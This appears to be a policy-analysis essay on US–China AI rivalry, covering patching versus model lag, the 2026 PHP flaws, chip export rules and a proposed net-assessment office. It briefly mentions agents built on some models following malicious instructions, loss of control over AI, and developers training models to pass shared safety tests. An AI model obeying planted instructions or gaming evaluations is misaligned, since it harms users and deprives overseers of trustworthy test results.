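| 0 months | 3 months | 12 months |

An official who knows only the lag can't tell how much danger there is. If China cut the lag from 7 months to 4, a country that patches in 3 months would be no worse off, while one that needs 12 would be exposed for 3 months longer. A one-sided estimate of Chinese hacking would leave out patching time, because slow patching is an American weakness, even though it is the number American officials can do most about.

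A net assessor would run the same calculation for China, where the lag that reassures Americans could alarm officials. If American attackers get the new capability first, Chinese defenders have to wait 7 months for an equal model before they can start patching. They would be exposed for 10 months if patching takes 3 months, and for 19 if it takes 12. The exposure would be shorter for software that both countries use, because a patch that Americans publish also protects Chinese machines. Chinese defenders can also pay to use some American models, but they can't count on having access. In June 2026 the U.S. government temporarily restricted foreigners' access to a new Anthropic system, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026).

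### The PHP flaws of October 2026

By some estimates, more than 70 percent of websites use the programming language PHP. In October 2026 its maintainers patched two flaws that let an outsider run commands on a server without logging in. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) gives enough of the history to try the model on a real case.

An outside audit had found one of the flaws in 2024. Nobody knew how to exploit it, and PHP's small security team, which worked by consensus, could not agree on a fix that wouldn't cause problems elsewhere. Work on a patch stalled and restarted for months. In 2026 researchers scanned PHP with AI tools from Anthropic and OpenAI, and on 11 August a researcher at Calif, a security company, reported how serious both flaws were. The patch came out on 21 October, 71 days later.

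The secret did not last quite that long. Rumors spread on social media about two days before the release, and Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack working. The PHP Foundation also says that Chainguard, a company with an advance copy of the patch, released it early, which gave attackers something to study. At least one attacker had already started by then. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to 17 October, 67 days after Calif's report. In the model's terms, the defenders had a lead of 67 days but needed 71 just to write and release the patch, so most users were exposed for at least 4 days before they could install it.

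Installation took longer, and the time varied widely. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes operators spending the day of the release working out whether they ran PHP at all. One scan found PHP at 5.1 million internet addresses, and at least 758,000 of them ran versions too old to receive the patch. The security group Cisco Talos estimated that roughly half of the vulnerable systems might never get the patch.

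If so, no single patching time describes all the servers, and a better measure is the share still open when the attackers arrive. Suppose owners never patch half of the servers, and each month they patch half of those still open among the rest. After 4 months about 53 percent of all the servers are still open, and after 7 months about 50 percent. Three extra months of lead would protect fewer than 3 servers in every 100, and replacing old servers would protect far more.

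The damage was much smaller than many people expected. GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026), a tracker based on decoy servers, had recorded 209,276 attempted attacks by 28 October, of which only two succeeded, both from the same address. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*, says he had expected a wave of mass break-ins. He thinks it didn't happen partly because the largest web hosts had received the patch in advance, and partly because the flaws were hard to use. Skilled attackers did better. Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reports that China-linked hackers used the flaws against targets in four countries and compromised 24 firewalls.

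By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security field had overreacted. The low number of successful attacks can't settle that, because it could mean either that the warnings were exaggerated or that people acted on them in time. Hundreds of sites went offline as a precaution on the day of the release. Officials knew then that the flaws could be exploited and that PHP was used almost everywhere, so the alarm was probably reasonable caution rather than threat inflation.

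The case shows several gaps in the model. It treats every server as equally valuable and every flaw as equally easy to use. It treats lag and patching time as independent, although attackers can learn from a published patch where to look. It also assumes that defenders start work when they get the capability, but PHP's maintainers had known of one flaw for about two years. Marshall's view that organizations seldom behave like a single efficient planner also applies to one's own side.

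### Asymmetries between the programs

The two countries want somewhat different things from AI. Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers want to use AI in factories, hospitals, laboratories and government offices, and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at a wide variety of tasks. America's four largest cloud companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, much of it on data centers, while Alibaba, one of China's biggest AI companies, planned to spend $53 billion over three years. Chan said that the United States would have the decisive advantage if the competition were only about compute and reaching AGI first.

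Some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, talk about building AGI, and the government's aims could change. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not yet as important there as in Silicon Valley. Analysts who measure China only by its distance from AGI may therefore underrate its progress toward its own goals, but they could be badly surprised if they assume it will never want AGI.

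The countries also face different shortages. China is short of advanced chips but added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, and Chan says that in four years it has built the equivalent of the American power grid. American companies can buy the chips but struggle to get enough electricity to run them. China therefore looks weaker than it is if an assessment counts only chips, and stronger than it is if the assessment counts only power plants.

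The American armed forces have access to better models but must bargain with the companies that make them. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won’t Be Won by the Best Model* reports that talks between the Pentagon and Anthropic broke down after the company refused to lift its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In the CNAS report *Red Lines*, Remler (2026) argues that no Chinese company could refuse such a request from the Communist Party. He also says that practical friction slows adoption in China, and an order to hand over software does not make soldiers use it well. The public evidence doesn't show which military is adopting AI faster.

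American dependence on Chinese models makes it harder to assess the two countries' programs separately. Chinese open-weight models are cheap and perform well, and Chan notes that Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on one from Alibaba. Remler cites an American government test from 2025 in which agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. This is a vulnerability for American companies that use such agents, but also for the Chinese companies and agencies that use the same models. A report about Chinese threats could easily omit the Chinese vulnerability.

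A lead can also vanish through theft. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, argue that these files are softer targets than nuclear secrets because they sit in private companies' networked data centers, often with inadequate security. In the cyber example, suppose there is a one-in-five chance that attackers steal the defenders' model on the first day. With 12 months of patching, the expected exposure rises from 5 months to

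0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 12 = 6.4 months

Adding a month to the lag would now reduce this by only 0.8 months, because a longer lag doesn't help if the attackers already have the model. Cutting patching time by a month would still reduce it by a full month.

A country can also lose ground through its own accidents, and an estimate of China alone would leave out American ones. CNAS lists large-scale loss of control over AI as one of five ways AGI could shift the balance of power. An accident that stopped work at American laboratories for three months would halve a six-month lead. Arbel and Tokson worry that racing makes such accidents more likely by rewarding shortcuts, and they quote Hegseth as saying that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment (AI that doesn't fully do what people intend). Chinese developers may be running greater risks with weaker systems, since Chan reports that their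 models lag behind American ones in basic safety features.

### How the chip rule could change China's program

Since 19 November 2026, an American rule has required licenses for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained that month. Chinese laboratories had been using data centers abroad to run Nvidia chips they could not import. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost this access entirely.

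Suppose that each Moonshot model is 6 months behind the best American model when it is released. The lag grows until the next release, so it averages 9 months if Moonshot releases a model every 6 months, and 12 months if it releases one every 12 months. In the cyber example, an extra 3 months of lag would cut American exposure from 5 months to 2 if patching takes 12 months, but would make no difference if patching takes 3 months. China's overall lag would probably grow less than Moonshot's, because other Chinese laboratories will release models between Moonshot's releases.

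China will also respond. Chan, testifying before the rule existed, argued that earlier export controls had slowed Chinese AI in the near term but might speed up Chinese chipmaking in the longer term. Before 2023, Nvidia had at least 90 percent of China's market for AI chips. By 2025, Chinese companies had 41 percent. Chinese factories hope to raise their output of advanced chips from 20,000 wafers a year to 100,000 within a year or two. (A wafer is the disc of silicon from which manufacturers cut chips.)

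It is uncertain how much of this the controls caused, for the same reason that no one can say how much of Soviet air defense was a response to American bombers. In 2014, years before the controls, China announced a plan to lead in every major part of the industry by 2030. Chan thinks American restrictions greatly sped up an existing effort. If he is right, the new rule gives the United States a longer lead now in exchange for a more self-sufficient rival later. Whether that is a good trade depends on how Americans use the extra months. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* argues more generally that a bet that looks good in isolation can turn out badly once rivals react.

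Selling chips also has drawbacks. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, its second most powerful AI chip, to approved Chinese customers. Supporters of such sales would rather have Chinese AI run on American chips than give China more reason to build its own. Colin Kahl, a former under secretary of defense for policy, warns in *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) that the sales could help Chinese companies spread cheaper technology around the world. A Chinese planner who saw Washington loosen one restriction and then tighten another within a year would have good reason not to depend on American chips, whether Washington was allowing or restricting sales.

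### Relative and absolute risk

Remler would base policy on what Chinese systems can already do, such as run a cyberattack without human help, rather than on how far China is behind. A system that can do that threatens Americans whether or not an American system is better. He also thinks that relative rankings breed "complacency when the U.S. lead grows and defeatism when the gap narrows".

The cyber example partly supports him, because organizations that are slow to patch their software are exposed even with a 10-month lag. But a list of what Chinese models can do doesn't account for patching. A model that can break into unpatched servers is a serious danger to a hospital with old software, but much less of one to a hospital that has updated it. An estimate that judges Chinese systems without considering American defenses is one-sided.

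The two measures suit different dangers. If a defense takes 5 years to build, as one against a new biological weapon might, a 7-month lag leaves 53 months of exposure and a 4-month lag leaves 56. That difference hardly matters, so Remler's question about what the rival can do is close to the right one. If defenders can act within a few months, the lag matters a great deal. In a direct contest, such as two companies competing for a customer, the relative measure may be nearly all that matters.

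Kahl objects to the idea of a single AI race. He describes separate contests over models, computing infrastructure, global standards and the use of AI in machines, and expects that each country may lead in some of them. Kahl and Mitre counted five races in an earlier essay, *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, including one to bring AI into national security organizations. Separating the races in this way resembles the first step of a net assessment, which is choosing the competition to study.

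Kahl and Remler's most useful disagreement is about whether an advantage in one area carries over to others. Kahl says it does not do so automatically. Remler thinks that economic growth, the military and surveillance all draw on the same research, talent and compute, so a breakthrough in one strengthens the rest. The evidence on models somewhat supports Kahl, since Chinese laboratories have come close to American scores with far less compute. But this evidence does little to show whether a better model quickly produces a better army.

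Arbel and Tokson go further and argue that the competition has no finish line. They think that leaders in AI tend to help their rivals advance. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that worked through problems at length before answering. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but the release showed other companies that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had a similar model four months later. Arbel and Tokson concede that some leads last for decades, as in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines. They also acknowledge that AI able to improve itself could turn a small lead into a large one, though they doubt that the gains would compound fast enough. If they are wrong, the case for speeding up becomes much stronger.

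### Have companies inflated the race?

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that American companies have exaggerated the Chinese threat for their own benefit. It cites a New Yorker report that Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024, opponents of a California AI safety bill claimed that it would let China take the lead. When the Trump administration asked for comments on its AI plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support every proposal.

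The 2017 claim looks like threat inflation, since nothing public from the time supports it. China published a national AI plan that year that aimed to lead the world by 2030, but it was a plan for broad development, not a secret crash program to build AGI. Transformer argues that even now China's main AI strategy does not mention AGI, and that the government has not gathered the country's compute in one place, as a serious national AGI program would require. Chan's comparison to a Manhattan Project refers to China's current effort to make chips.

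Other claims are harder to classify. The claim that regulation will help China is a forecast, which may be self-serving and still be right. Citing the same rivalry, Anthropic wants tighter controls on chips, while Nvidia, which sells them, says that America wins by sharing its technology. Like military services competing for money, companies may correct each other on chips, but less often on claims that would help them all, such as arguments for weaker regulation.

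Funding can't explain every view in this debate. Coefficient Giving, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks, is Transformer's main funder and also paid for Remler's report, yet one argues that Americans have exaggerated the race and the other that they have neglected the danger from Chinese AI.

Some warnings that the gap is closing come from AI companies. Anthropic describes a possible 2028 in which China is catching up with America or even overtaking it, and urges the United States not to squander its advantage. Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories, so stricter limits on them would help its business. China's lag in late 2026 was close to its average since 2023, which gives the warning only modest support. But Anthropic is warning about what would happen if Americans made it easier for China to catch up, and a steady lag under past restrictions can't refute that.

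### Who is supposed to compare the programs

In July 2025, four months after Hegseth ordered ONA closed, the White House published an AI Action Plan that gave parts of ONA's old job to several agencies. Under the plan, the government was to evaluate Chinese models for national security risks, and the intelligence agencies were to work with CAISI, the Department of Energy and White House offices to collect intelligence on foreign AI projects. The Pentagon and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence were to keep updating what the plan calls AI net assessments, their joint assessments of how far American and rival security agencies had adopted AI.

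The public results are mostly tests of models. The Wilson Center's audit, current to 27 August 2026, lists CAISI's evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 and its joint assessment of Kimi K3 with the British institute. The audit found no public record of how agencies had used these findings when buying software or protecting infrastructure. Of the plan's 103 recommendations, 33 could not be verified from public sources. It describes no published comparison of military adoption, though the Pentagon could have completed a secret one.

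CAISI compares models well, but it would be poorly placed to conduct a full net assessment. It belongs to the Commerce Department, which also restricts chip sales to China and runs a program to promote exports of American AI. Those duties give the department an interest in particular findings, much as the Air Force had when it estimated Soviet missiles. CAISI also has no evident reason to study how quickly American hospitals patch their servers or whether American soldiers trust their software.

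Outside proposals tend to ask for more information about China. Remler wants the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese model release and a report on China's AI industry twice a year. Speed would help defenders, but testers need time to learn how to run a new model properly, as CAISI's work on GLM-5.2 showed. CNAS (2023) called for "net assessment of" China's military AI, but this could produce a one-sided estimate. *Superpowers and AGI* recommends tracking the resources that go into AGI and the performance of the most advanced systems, without limiting this to China. JPMorganChase has already attempted a broader comparison of the United States and China on seven dimensions, and finds hardware the clearest American advantage and energy a growing Chinese one.

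### Would a new office calm the rivalry?

An office without chips to sell or exports to promote could correct some alarming claims. In July 2026, it could have pointed out that Kimi K3's coding result did not indicate its hacking ability, without waiting for a company or newspaper to take an interest. It could also show officials which dangers they can reduce at home. For example, PHP's maintainers needed more people and a way to settle disagreements, and providing both would not have threatened China.

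The same comparison could also suggest ways to attack. An official who learns that China would be exposed for 10 to 19 months may see a temporary opportunity. *Superpowers and AGI* contains both cautious and aggressive ideas, as Marshall's work did. It recommends diplomatic channels with China, an exercise to test when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from building AGI, and preparations to steal the technology if China gets it first.

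The Action Plan opens by declaring a race for "global dominance" in AI. Transformer reports that at a conference in Shanghai that summer, a Chinese participant said this language made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. Arbel and Tokson warn that such talk can create a security dilemma. An office might ease that dilemma by publishing sober comparisons. It could not do so if it reported only in secret, and leaks of its more aggressive studies would make the dilemma worse.

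A new office would probably lower some exaggerated estimates but also give officials better ideas for putting pressure on China, as the chip rule does. Its work would depend on what officials asked it to study. If they asked only how to stay ahead, it would look for Chinese weaknesses. If they also asked which dangers the two countries share, it would have to study accidents, criminals and insecure software, where a Chinese failure could hurt Americans.

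Some of those findings might be worth sharing with Beijing. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. Chan suggests using such channels to exchange information about suspicious patterns of use. A criminal can split a job between American and Chinese models so that neither company sees enough to be suspicious unless they compare records.

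Sharing flaws in common software would help both countries' defenders. In the example, if Americans told China about a flaw and its patch as soon as they had them, China's exposure would fall from 10 months to 3 or less. American spies would lose a way into Chinese networks and would surely object. Shared secrets can also leak, as happened in the PHP case even among companies that were all trying to protect the same servers.

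Full assessments would be much harder to share because they would reveal what American intelligence can see, including any smuggling routes it is watching. Chinese officials might also dismiss a reassuring assessment as a trick, much as American analysts dismissed signs of Soviet fear in 1983 as propaganda. The two governments could instead exchange safety tests for each to run on its own models, so that neither had to trust the other's description of its systems. But a developer that had seen the questions could train its models to pass the tests.
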